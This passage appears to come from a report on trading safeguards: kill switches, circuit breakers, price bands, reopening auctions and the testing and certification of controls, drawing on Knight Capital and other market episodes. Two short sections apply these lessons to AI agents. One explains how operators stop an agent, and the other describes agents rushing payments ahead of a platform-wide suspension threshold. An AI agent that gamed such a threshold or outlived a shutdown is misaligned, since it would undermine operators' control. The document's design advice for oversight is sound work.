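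False stops are more likely on busy days, because many healthy firms may approach their limits together. The working group suggested adjusting limits for changes in the market's total volume, which would reduce false stops. But trading volume on the morning of Knight's accident rose to about six times its recent average, and much of that was probably Knight's own trading. A limit that rose with volume would have become looser as the accident got worse. Excluding a firm's own trades from the calculation would be safer, as would setting a maximum that no adjustment can exceed.

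In Institutional Investor's *Kill Switches Come to Life*, Eric Noll of Nasdaq accepted that a switch at one exchange can't cover the others, but thought it would still be worthwhile. Stopping a firm on only one exchange can also do harm. Suppose a firm buys $30 million of a stock on one exchange and sells the same amount on another. Its total position is zero, but its exposure on each exchange is $30 million. If the second exchange has a lower limit and stops the firm halfway through the sale, the firm is left holding $15 million of stock it meant to sell.

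A central switch would avoid this. The working group wanted to explore one at DTCC's clearing houses, which receive trades from all the exchanges. But DTCC didn't always receive them promptly, because some firms netted their trades and reported only the result late in the day. One of the clearing houses had asked the SEC in 2006 to require nearly immediate reporting, but the SEC still hadn't approved the request six years later.

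Some also suspected that firms would set their thresholds too high because they wouldn't want to cut themselves off. Merrill Lynch's 25-million-share order limits show that the suspicion was reasonable. NYSE presented its voluntary tools as a balance between the opposing views, according to Markets Media's *Stronger Trading Safeguards Needed*. Citadel proposed a second switch, controlled by the exchange, as a backstop for when a member's own settings fail. The exchange could set that switch's limit so high that genuine trading would almost never reach it, and it would still have stopped Knight early.

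### What a stop leaves behind

After a kill switch stops a program, the firm can still gain or lose money on the positions it already holds. Stopping can even increase the risk. Suppose a program buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of share index futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone stops the program between the two trades, a 2% fall costs the firm about $200,000. If the program had finished, a gain on the futures would have made up most of that loss. So someone has to know which trades are unfinished, either before using the switch or straight after.

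One solution is a mode that allows only orders that reduce risk. A firm that holds 4,000 shares may sell them but may not buy more. It may not sell 5,000 either, since that would leave it 1,000 shares short. The check has to include open orders, or the firm could send two orders to sell 4,000 shares each and both might trade.

This requires an accurate count of the firm's positions. Knight's staff would have struggled to set up such a mode that morning because their screen was delayed. An exchange can't easily do it for a firm, because it doesn't know what the firm holds elsewhere. A simple version would also block the sale of index futures in the earlier example, since the sale creates a new position even though it reduces overall risk. It therefore makes sense to let a person approve hedges and to send them through a separate system while the faulty program stays off.

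Knight's unwanted positions, totaling $6.65 billion, were almost five times its shareholders' equity and far too large to sell quietly. It reportedly sold them to Goldman Sachs at a discount. If it sold all of them this way, each percentage point of discount cost it $66.5 million.

Knight's long and short positions largely protected it against a move in the whole market, because a 5% rise in every stock would have changed its result by only about $17.5 million. But Knight's own buying had pushed some prices up and its selling had pushed others down. If the stocks it had bought fell by 5% and the ones it had sold recovered by 5%, it would have lost about $333 million. Anyone who bought the portfolio had to allow for that risk, and so did Knight if it held on to the positions.

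The outcome depended mostly on how long the trading ran. At the average rate, a stop after five minutes would have left Knight with positions worth about half its equity, which it could have sold over several days. Instead, the firm needed rescue money to survive the week, and its rival Getco later took it over (Better Markets, *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors*, 2014).

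Knight also could not rely on the exchanges to undo its trades. Their rules on clearly erroneous trades depended on how far the price had moved, not on whether the firm had meant to trade. For an error that affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%, so few of Knight's trades qualified. The working group noted that Knight's volume was abnormal but that prices had not moved far enough for the rules to help. The rules gave more help to a firm whose error was in a single stock. After Merrill Lynch's mistaken Anadarko orders in 2013, the exchanges cancelled trades at least about 3% below the earlier price, because the error involved only one stock, and a fairly expensive one.

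Cancelling a trade can hurt the party on the other side. Someone who sold 1,000 shares to Knight for $11,000 might already have spent the money on another stock. Cancellation would return the unwanted shares and take back the $11,000. Traders need to know quickly whether a trade will stand, so the working group insisted on fixed numerical thresholds and opposed giving exchanges more discretion. Strict rules also give firms a reason to prevent mistakes, since they can't expect to have the resulting trades cancelled.

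EU law makes a similar distinction. A venue must be able to cancel trades when its own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. The requirement doesn't mention faults in a member's software, although each venue must publish a policy on when it will cancel trades.

### Stopping an AI agent

To stop an AI agent, the operator should revoke its credentials as well as end its running program. If the operator only ends the program, a scheduled task may restart it, or another agent it gave the credentials to may carry on. Revoking the credentials blocks further actions even if a copy is still running, provided outside systems check for revocation rather than accept an old login until it expires. Each agent, and each task it performs, needs its own credentials, because revoking a shared set stops everything that uses it, just as blocking an identifier shared by five trading desks stops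 all five. The operator also has to cancel pending actions, such as scheduled payments, and then check with the outside systems that nothing more is happening. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, including half-finished work. If it has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the new one, the customer has no seat, so a person needs a list of unfinished tasks and a way to complete or reverse them without turning the agent back on.

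## Halting a whole market: circuit breakers and how trading restarts

A kill switch stops one firm's trading, while a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, so nobody has to work out first whose orders are at fault. But traders know in advance what will trigger the pause and may change their behaviour in response, and afterwards they all have to find new prices together.

### The US rules in regular hours

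A 7% fall in the S&P 500 is the first of three thresholds for a market-wide halt. The table shows all three, as given in Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions*, for an index that closed at 7,000 the day before.

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | 6,090 | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
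| 20% | 5,600 | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

If the index falls to 6,510 at 11:00 a.m., trading in every listed stock stops until at least 11:15. If the index then recovers to 6,700 and drops to 6,510 again that afternoon, trading continues, because each of the first two levels can cause only one halt a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The index would have to fall to 6,090 to cause another halt.

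Stock options and share index futures also stop trading when the stock market halts. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its S&P 500 futures halt only when the stock market does, and resume ten minutes after the halt began. This is five minutes before any stock can reopen, so stock traders can see a price for the whole index before they have to price individual companies.

Market-wide circuit breakers measure each day's fall from the previous day's close, so a large loss spread over several days may not trigger them. In April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% one day and 6.0% the next, losing more than 10% in two days without a halt.

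Individual securities have price bands, which exchanges call "limit up-limit down". Each band is centred on a reference price, which is the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. The band normally extends 5% either side for a large company's stock and 10% for most others. Stocks at $3 or less have wider bands.

An example in the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) starts with a reference price of $25, which puts the price bands at $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers lower the best offer to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. It cannot trade below that price, and buyers have 15 seconds to take the shares on offer. If they do, or if the sellers cancel their offers, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

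In 2025, US securities entered a limit state 97,195 times, and about one in nine led to a trading pause. The fifteen seconds allowed before a pause are evidently enough for a buyer to appear most of the time.

Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a price moves but not how far. A stock that falls steadily by 1% a minute will be about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well inside a 5% band, so it could lose 45% of its value in an hour without a pause. It would have to fall by roughly 2% a minute to trigger one.

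The exchanges made no substantive changes to the bands in 2025. Pauses rose by 22.5% that year, to 10,763, but the committee that runs the plan saw no need to adjust the percentages. It worked mainly on bands for a new night trading session.

### New bands for overnight trading

US exchanges scheduled overnight trading to start late on Sunday, December 6, 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The market-wide halts don't cover those hours. Instead, stocks have a fixed price band from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., under a plan amendment that the SEC approved in August (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026).

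The band uses two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. It runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher. If a company closes at $50, reports bad results and trades at $46 in the evening, its band is $36.80 to $60. A band based on the close alone would have stopped at $40, only 13% below the evening price, and might have blocked a genuine reaction to the news.

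For stocks that close at $1 or more, each side of the band must also be at least $3 from the reference price. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but this minimum makes the bands very loose for low-priced stocks. A $5 stock can trade between $2 and $8, and a $3 stock has no effective lower limit.

Trading doesn't pause when a price reaches the overnight band. The exchange that lists the stock can decide to halt it, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) explains that the exchanges expect too few orders at night for a reopening auction to work well. It seems better to keep a market shut until it can restart properly.

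The exchanges expect the bands to affect about one security a night. They based this estimate on trading at Blue Ocean, an existing overnight venue that rejects orders 20% away from a reference price. They couldn't see the rejected orders, so they counted trading at least 18% away from that price instead. The estimate is reasonable for ordinary nights but is of little use for predicting what would happen in a crisis, when the bands would matter most. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands in 2027 with ones that move with the market.

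S&P 500 futures already trade through the night. They can't move more than 7% from the afternoon's price, and CME pauses them for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the CFTC and SEC, describes the shortest halt in this history, which also has the best reputation. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed firms then traded many of the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

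Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the futures fell by more than 5%. Buy orders near the market price shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Stop Logic triggers a pause when the orders about to trade would push the price beyond a set range, so it can halt trading before a chain of automatic sales goes through.

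When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling for about another six minutes as prices recovered. The pause had given buyers time to return without removing the seller. The five-second pause was too short to be useful to a person, but long enough for trading software to cancel its old orders and calculate new ones.

The joint report makes the pause look very effective, but this is a single case, and the price might have turned anyway. The pause didn't protect individual stocks, which had no pause of their own. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from what those securities had been worth moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

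NYSE could slow trading in individual stocks. That afternoon it switched some of its listings from automated trading to manual auctions, according to WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. But orders went to other exchanges, where the same stocks continued to trade. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another share index, and the Dow's largest drop that day was about 9%.

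WatersTechnology's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers in Case of Emergency* reports that the SEC responded with circuit breakers for each stock and left a new market-wide rule for later. The single-stock pauses applied on every exchange. In 2013, exchanges began replacing them with price bands and adopted today's market-wide thresholds.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

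The index fell 5% early that afternoon. After trading resumed, its loss reached 7% in less than ten minutes, and the market closed. On January 7, the index was down 5% by 9:42 a.m. Trading restarted at 9:57, and the index fell to the second threshold about two minutes later, after roughly a quarter of an hour of trading in total. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening. A spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission conceded that it had something of a "magnet effect", meaning that the nearby threshold had sped up the selling.

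The weakening currency was also pushing prices down, and many people expected heavy selling because a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire on January 8. The market would probably have fallen that week even without a circuit breaker. But these pressures don't easily explain why prices fell the last two percentage points so quickly after each restart.

The thresholds were poorly chosen for this market. China's share indexes had often moved by 5% in a day during 2015, so halts were likely to be fairly common. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry.

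New York had tried a similar arrangement. On October 27, 1997, the thresholds were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow, or about 4.5% and 7.1%. The Dow reached the first at 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading for 30 minutes. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow reached the second threshold at 3:30, which closed the market early. The following year, the exchanges replaced these thresholds with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

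### The four US halts of March 2020

The US market-wide breaker didn't trip again until the pandemic, when it halted trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% threshold.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

investingLive's *US equity futures circuit break triggered* (2020) reported that S&P 500 futures had fallen to their overnight limit before the first of these halts. The limit was then 5%, and the futures could not trade below it until 9:30. By 9:34 the stock market had fallen 7%, so the overnight limit had delayed part of the fall but not prevented it.

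Prices closed lower than the halt level on three of the four days, so the breaker didn't stop the decline. It is meant to give people time to find money, check their positions and send new orders. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and that the thresholds and the 15 minutes were appropriate. The exchanges had an interest in a good result, since they run the mechanism. But the market never fell 13%, and none of the restarts was followed by a rush to the second threshold like China's.

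On March 16, the halt began one second after the open. The working group considered preventing halts so early in the day but decided against it. The SEC approved the breaker as a permanent rule in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), after it had run for years as a pilot.

### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea's circuit breaker tripped more often than any other in 2026. The Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes if its main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% and stays down that far for more than a minute. It does the same at 15% and closes the market at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

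*Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026) counts the KOSPI halt on November 6 as the tenth of the year. It may have been the eleventh, because the newspaper called both the July 13 and July 28 halts the seventh. Most of the year's halts followed sharp falls in chipmakers' shares. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes halts of the KOSPI on July 28 and July 29, and of both the KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market on October 15.

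The halts didn't hold the index up for long. Going by CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026), it stood at about 7,404 around the time of the July 7 halt. Three weeks later, after two more halts, it had fallen 16% to about 6,212.

South Korea also has a milder tool called a sidecar, which briefly restricts program trading but leaves other orders alone. On July 28, the exchange used sidecars on both markets, and the KOSPI still fell 8%. It used another on November 5, as reported in The Korea Herald's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and had to halt the whole market the next morning. These cases don't prove that sidecars are useless, because days when a sidecar keeps the market from falling 8% attract less attention.

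### Does a threshold attract the price?

The theory of the magnet effect goes back at least to Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In the paper's model, traders who need to buy or sell would normally spread their trades over time, because large trades move the price against them. If they think a halt may stop them from finishing, they make the later trades sooner. That moves the price further and makes the halt more likely.

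Here is the calculation for an imaginary fund with 100,000 shares to sell. If it sells them all now, it pushes the price down and loses $100,000. If it sells half now and half in an hour, it loses $25,000 each time, or $50,000 in total. But if a halt prevents the second sale, the fund can't pay investors who want their money back, and this costs it $200,000. With a probability p of a halt, the average cost of waiting is

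$25,000 + (1 − p) × $25,000 + p × $200,000 = $50,000 + $175,000 × p.

This exceeds $100,000 once p is above about 29%, and the fund then does better to sell everything at once. Its sale moves the price twice as far as selling half the shares would have, which raises p for the next fund. This can happen without the fund panicking or making a mistake.

Subrahmanyam also considered traders who can choose between two markets. As the price approaches the threshold in the main market, some move to the second market, which becomes more volatile while the main market becomes calmer. A breaker that covers only one market may therefore look successful.

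Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing describe a different mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors who are optimistic about shares borrow money from pessimistic investors to buy more. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimists can sell gradually as prices fall and always repay their loans.

During a halt the optimists can't sell. In the model, the shares could lose any amount of their value in the meantime, so any debt might ruin the optimists. They therefore have to repay everything by the time the market closes, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to buy the shares. The pessimists then set the price, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth. Because everyone can foresee this, prices are lower and more volatile well before the threshold, and more likely to reach it, than they would be without a circuit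 breaker.

In that model, trading stops for the rest of the day. A 15-minute halt leaves much less time for something terrible to happen, so the pressure to repay should be weaker. The model therefore describes China's second threshold better than it describes the first two US ones.

The magnet effect is hard to test for because something other than the threshold has usually moved the price close to it. If bad news has just pushed an index down 6%, the index may quickly fall another percentage point whether or not a halt is set at 7%. A good study needs to estimate how the price would have moved without the threshold.

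Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied five-minute price changes on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where no stock could move more than 7% in a day. After allowing for the stocks' usual momentum and volatility, they found that prices sped up significantly as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. The weak evidence at the lower limit is a problem for the theory as an explanation of crashes, because fear of being locked in should matter at least as much to sellers. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied NYSE orders during the October 1997 halts and found that traders brought their trades forward as the market approached closure.

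Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) had a more natural comparison in futures on the Nikkei, a Japanese share index, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore. Osaka had the stricter price limits. If those limits attracted prices, Osaka prices should have moved toward them in a way that Singapore prices did not. The study found no sign of this. However, traders in Osaka could still use the Singapore market, so they had less reason to fear being trapped in their positions.

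Abad and Pascual (2007) studied the Spanish stock exchange, where a stock that reached its price limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes. They found that prices didn't speed up as they approached the limit. In the US, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compared Nasdaq stocks with and without the new pauses and found that traders did behave differently when a pause was likely. The pauses broke price trends and helped the market find new prices, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher afterwards.

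The magnet effect seems to depend on what happens when a threshold is hit and how far away the next one is. It was clearest in New York in 1997 and China in 2016, where the second threshold ended trading for the day and was only two or three percentage points below the first. There is little sign of it where a short pause is followed by an auction, as in Spain, or where the next threshold is six points away, as in the US in 2020. These cases are few and differ in other ways, but they are still a good argument for short first halts and widely spaced thresholds.

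### How a reopening auction finds a price

After a halt, an exchange usually reopens a stock with an auction. The exchange gathers orders without executing them, then picks the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose the following orders are waiting for a stock that last traded at $24.

| Possible price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
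| $24.00 | 1,000 | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| $23.50 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| $23.00 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The stock reopens at $23.50, where 3,000 shares trade. In ordinary trading, the first sellers might have filled the few buy orders near $24 and then sold at whatever lower price was available. The auction lets buyers who take a few minutes to decide count as much as those who react in a millisecond.

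During the halt, Nasdaq publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders, so anyone can see whether a stock needs more buyers. It also sets a collar, which keeps the auction price within 5% of the last price. For a stock that last traded at $40, the collar is $38 to $42. If the orders would produce a price of $37.20 after 15 minutes, Nasdaq extends the halt by five minutes and lowers the bottom of the collar to $36, leaving the top at $42. The stock can then reopen at $37.20 if there are enough buyers to fill any sell orders that have no price limit.

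On NYSE's main exchange, the designated market maker sometimes runs the reopening auction by hand, so a stock may reopen later than the 15-minute minimum. If a stock hasn't reopened by 3:50 p.m., NYSE keeps it closed until the closing auction. After a 20% fall in the market, trading resumes at the usual time the next day. NYSE changed its rule on that next-day restart in March 2020, between the first and last of that month's four halts, according to an SEC notice.

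Most orders placed before a halt stay at the exchange unless the firm cancels them. NYSE removes hidden orders itself and accepts cancellations throughout the halt. A firm's software has to account for the remaining orders, because one sent in a calm market could trade in the first auction after a crash.

### Why prices were hard to find on August 24, 2015

Price bands can also make a restart harder. On Monday, August 24, 2015, after heavy falls in Asia, US exchanges paused trading in 471 individual securities a total of 1,278 times, according to the SEC staff's *Research Note: Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*. The average day in 2025 had 43 such pauses.

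Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Professional traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. When the fund is cheaper than its basket, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. That morning, many NYSE stocks had not opened several minutes after 9:30, and others were paused. Traders could not work out what a basket was worth or sell the shares in it, so many stopped buying the funds.

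Investors' automatic sell orders then met very few buyers. The price of one fund, which held all the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, fell by more than 40% within minutes, far more than the value of the shares it held. The S&P 500 index was also unreliable, because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't opened. It showed a fall of only about 5%, while the largest fund that tracks it had fallen nearly 8%. The market-wide circuit breaker, which depends on the index, didn't trigger.

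The bands then slowed the recovery. When a fund reopened at far too low a price, its new bands were centered on that price. Suppose a fund worth $70 had dropped to $45. Bands were twice their normal width in the first 15 minutes, so the fund could rise by about 10% before the next pause. At that rate, it would need five steps to get back to $70, and five pauses would take at least 25 minutes. Some securities paused ten times or more that day. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most of these funds, also kept its reopening auctions within narrow collars, so they often couldn't reach a sensible price either.

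The exchanges have since changed how trading starts and restarts:

- Since 2016, if a stock opens without a trade, its first reference price is the previous day's close. The old rule used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, which could be absurd when few people were posting any.
- Since 2017, other exchanges have had to wait until the listing exchange reopens a paused stock. They could previously resume by themselves if it took longer than ten minutes.
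- Auctions now wait and widen their collars when the price lies outside them, as in the $40 example. A stock may stay shut for longer, but it is less likely to reopen at a bad price and pause again.
- The doubled bands at the open have gone. Large stocks still have doubled bands in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Eric Pollackov, writing about the 2017 amendment, called it progress toward a more standardized way to reopen.

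The change to the collars matters most. In 2015, a pause ended after a fixed time, even if the market wasn't ready. Now a pause lasts for a minimum time, and the stock reopens once buyers and sellers roughly agree on a price. South Korea goes further with single stocks, replacing the pause with a two-minute auction. There were a record 29,357 of these auctions in the first half of 2026, according to Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

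### One trigger for many AI agents

A platform that runs thousands of AI agents might suspend all of them when, for example, total payments in an hour pass a set amount. If the agents can see that total, or learn from experience when suspensions come, an agent with a deadline has the same reason to hurry as the imaginary fund, and its early payments bring the suspension closer. The agents don't need to coordinate for this to happen, and copies of one model are likely to reach the same conclusion at the same moment. If every agent resumes at once after a suspension, they all retry their blocked payments together and may trigger another one within seconds. The market record suggests keeping the first suspension short, setting the next threshold well above the first, and letting agents back in gradually once the platform has checked that the outside systems are working and that each agent's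 waiting tasks still make sense.

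## Testing, reviewing and certifying the controls

The Korea Exchange's circuit breaker tripped about ten times in 2026, so traders there know it works. A firm's own kill switch may go unused for years, and an ordinary software change can break it without anyone noticing. Knight broke Power Peg's share count that way in 2005 and didn't find out until 2012. A firm has to test a stop to know, before an emergency, that it works. Regulators in the US and Europe also want firms to review their controls every year and document the results.

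### Making an inventory

Testing starts with a list of the firm's trading programs, the routes their orders take to the market and the controls on each route. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found that most kept complete lists of their algorithms. Many of the lists included each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people approved to run it and the markets it traded on. Some didn't say who could run an algorithm, which staff would need to know quickly in an emergency.

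FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* also recommends a short description of each strategy, so that compliance staff and regulators don't have to start by reading code.

A list organised by control can hide a gap that a list organised by route would show. Knight had checks in three systems ahead of its router, so a list of its controls would have looked adequate, even though only a weak price check covered orders leaving the router.

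### Releasing new code in stages

The European Commission's regulation for algorithmic trading firms, usually called RTS 6, requires them to test new programs away from live trading. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each release. Before release, the firm must also set limits on the number of securities and venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders, so that a mistake missed in testing has a smaller effect at first.

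FINRA suggests that people other than the developers do the testing and that a new strategy begin as a small pilot. Some of the firms the FCA reviewed sent a few small live trades first and studied them closely. Many also gave an established algorithm a full review before using it in a new market.

Knight released its retail code in stages too, but nobody checked each stage. The NYSE program didn't begin until August 1, so the orders that would have exposed the fault probably didn't arrive before then. A staged release tests a program only if the program does some of its real work at each stage.

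The second reviewer's main job is to confirm that every server runs the intended version. Software can do most of this by comparing the files on each server, but someone has to read the result before trading starts.

### Removing code that nobody uses

A firm should either delete old functions from its live servers or keep testing them. Knight did neither with Power Peg for nine years. According to the SEC, other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and releasing code, but none covered the router.

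Deleting code is a change that needs its own test. Knight tried to remove Power Peg, add the retail code and reuse the flag in a single release, so the flag still activated Power Peg on the server that missed the release. It would have been safer to delete Power Peg, confirm that it was gone from all eight servers, and then install the new code. Using a new flag would have been safer still, because the old software would probably have ignored it. Firms can archive old versions, as FINRA recommends, without leaving them where an order can start them.

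### Conformance tests and stress tests

A conformance test checks that a firm's software works properly with an exchange's systems. RTS 6 requires one when a firm joins a venue, before it releases a new or materially changed program, and after the venue materially changes its systems. Passing the test is weak evidence that the program's orders make sense. Knight's faulty router, for example, communicated with the exchanges well enough to produce 4 million executions.

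Limits need separate tests. FINRA advises firms to check that hard blocks trigger and to test them in unusual cases, such as a large order in a rarely traded stock. To test for a loop, the tester can make a router ignore its trade confirmations, and the check at the router's exit should block the first surplus child order. ESMA now expects a check on the cumulative size of child orders to catch such loops.

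A stress test checks whether systems can cope with heavy traffic. Under RTS 6, firms must test at least once a year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test must cover the firm's controls, including its kill switch and monitoring. A similar test of PMON, Knight's risk-monitoring tool, would probably have shown that it fell behind when trading was heavy.

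Testing at twice the previous peak is sensible for a busy day, but a faulty program may far exceed that rate. In 2021, Citigroup's router sent about 600 orders a second for a single customer order. The same fault in 100 customer orders at once could have produced 60,000 a second. A firm should therefore also test its kill switch at the fastest rate its software can reach.

### Rehearsing the kill switch

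RTS 6 requires firms to test their business continuity plans every year, but it doesn't explicitly require them to rehearse the kill switch. The plans must include a policy for using the kill switch, arrangements for shutting down a program and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. US rules don't require a kill switch, so they don't require a rehearsal either, though FINRA suggests that firms be able to disable an algorithm quickly and in very few steps.

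A useful rehearsal tests the people as well as the software. In a copy of the trading system, someone starts a program that sends bad orders, without telling the staff on duty what is wrong. An observer records how long the staff take to notice, decide and act. Afterwards, the staff compare their own records with the simulated exchange's to check that no orders remain open, and list the positions they would still hold. They should repeat the exercise with the usual network connection switched off.

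A copy can differ from the live system, so the firm also needs a small live test. It could place an order for one share at a price far from the market, use the kill switch and confirm with the exchange that the order was cancelled. It should then try to send another order, which the block should reject.

A few successful rehearsals don't prove much. If the stop fails with probability q each time, independently of the other times, the chance that it works in n rehearsals in a row is

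(1 − q)ⁿ.

A stop that fails one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of passing five yearly rehearsals in a row. Twelve successful monthly rehearsals are also weak evidence, because a stop with a 22% failure rate would pass all twelve about 5% of the time. Automated tests take little enough effort to run every day, and 250 successes in a row would be much stronger evidence that the stop works, but these tests don't show whether a person would press the button.

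Tests can also cause accidents, as Knight's disaster-recovery drill did in 2011. The SEC found that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data. Any rehearsal should end with a check that the live system has returned to normal.

### Written instructions for an emergency

Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Vague instructions wouldn't have helped much, because staff told to "disconnect if trading looks abnormal" would have to argue about what counts as abnormal. A better instruction might be "If unexplained positions exceed $5 million, disconnect the router, then call the head of technology", because it gives a specific threshold and puts the stop before the phone call.

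The instructions should also forbid staff from changing software on a system that is still connected to the market. Knight's technology team did this and spread the fault from one server to eight. Rehearsals are a good way to test whether the instructions are usable. Staff may discover that nobody on duty has the right password or can see the number that triggers the stop.

### The annual review and certificate in the US

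The Market Access Rule requires a broker to review its market access business at least once a year, following written procedures, and to keep a record of the review. The chief executive must certify each year that the firm's controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm conducted the review.

The SEC reports in its 2010 release that eleven comment letters on the proposed rule discussed the requirement for the chief executive to certify the controls. Some commenters wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. One argued that a chief executive is unlikely to be a specialist in computerised controls, so the firm would have to hire a consultant. The SEC expected specialists to do most of the work and the chief executive to review it. It kept the requirement because it wanted the most senior person at the firm to be responsible.

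The SEC estimated that an average firm would spend 45 hours a year reviewing the controls, fixing the procedures and keeping the records. Compliance lawyers would spend 20 hours on this work, a compliance manager 20 and the chief executive five. The estimate included no time for engineers, although the SEC separately allowed 115 hours for maintaining the technology and monitoring how well it worked. This division of labour makes it easy for the review to become a legal exercise.

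Commenters also complained that FINRA already required a similar certificate. FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to certify that the firm "has in place processes" to maintain and test its compliance policies. The SEC allowed firms to put both certificates in one document, provided it contained the substance of each.

### How Knight reviewed its own controls

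Knight's compliance department began its first assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011. Business and technology staff took part, and they concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON couldn't block an order.

This kind of review can be accurate and still miss a dangerous gap in the controls. A reviewer could confirm that PMON, a monitoring screen, displayed positions. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to start with a possible accident, such as a router that keeps buying, and ask which control would stop it.

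Knight's later reviews had the same weakness. The firm adopted written review procedures in August 2011, but staff disagreed about whether some of them required evaluating the controls or only checking that they existed. The one procedure meant to assess whether the controls were reasonable didn't cover the firm-wide capital threshold or duplicate orders, the two areas that mattered most a year later.

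Reviewers also spent a lot of time correcting Knight's description of its systems. A September 2011 version left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. The January 2012 version left out the market-making desk that had lost $7.5 million three months earlier, and Knight didn't add it until July.

The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, knowing that the description was still being revised. The certificate said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, which the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The SEC doesn't explain where the wording came from, but Knight may have copied it from FINRA's certificate, which has similar wording.

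The certification's wording violated the rule, but correcting it wouldn't have prevented the accident. Everyone who signed believed that Knight complied, so they would presumably have signed the correct version too. The settlement addressed the more important problem by requiring Knight to hire an independent consultant to review the router, the link between capital thresholds and orders, software releases and emergency procedures.

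### The EU's annual self-assessment

RTS 6 requires an algorithmic trading firm to assess itself every year and produce a validation report. The assessment must cover the firm's algorithms and trading systems, how it approves them, its continuity plans and its overall compliance with the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The risk management department writes the report with help from technical staff. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, then audit the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies.

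The EU process involves more departments than the US one but doesn't require a personal certificate from the chief executive. Under both, the firm judges its own work, though an internal auditor is less likely than a trading desk to overlook a gap because closing it would cost money.

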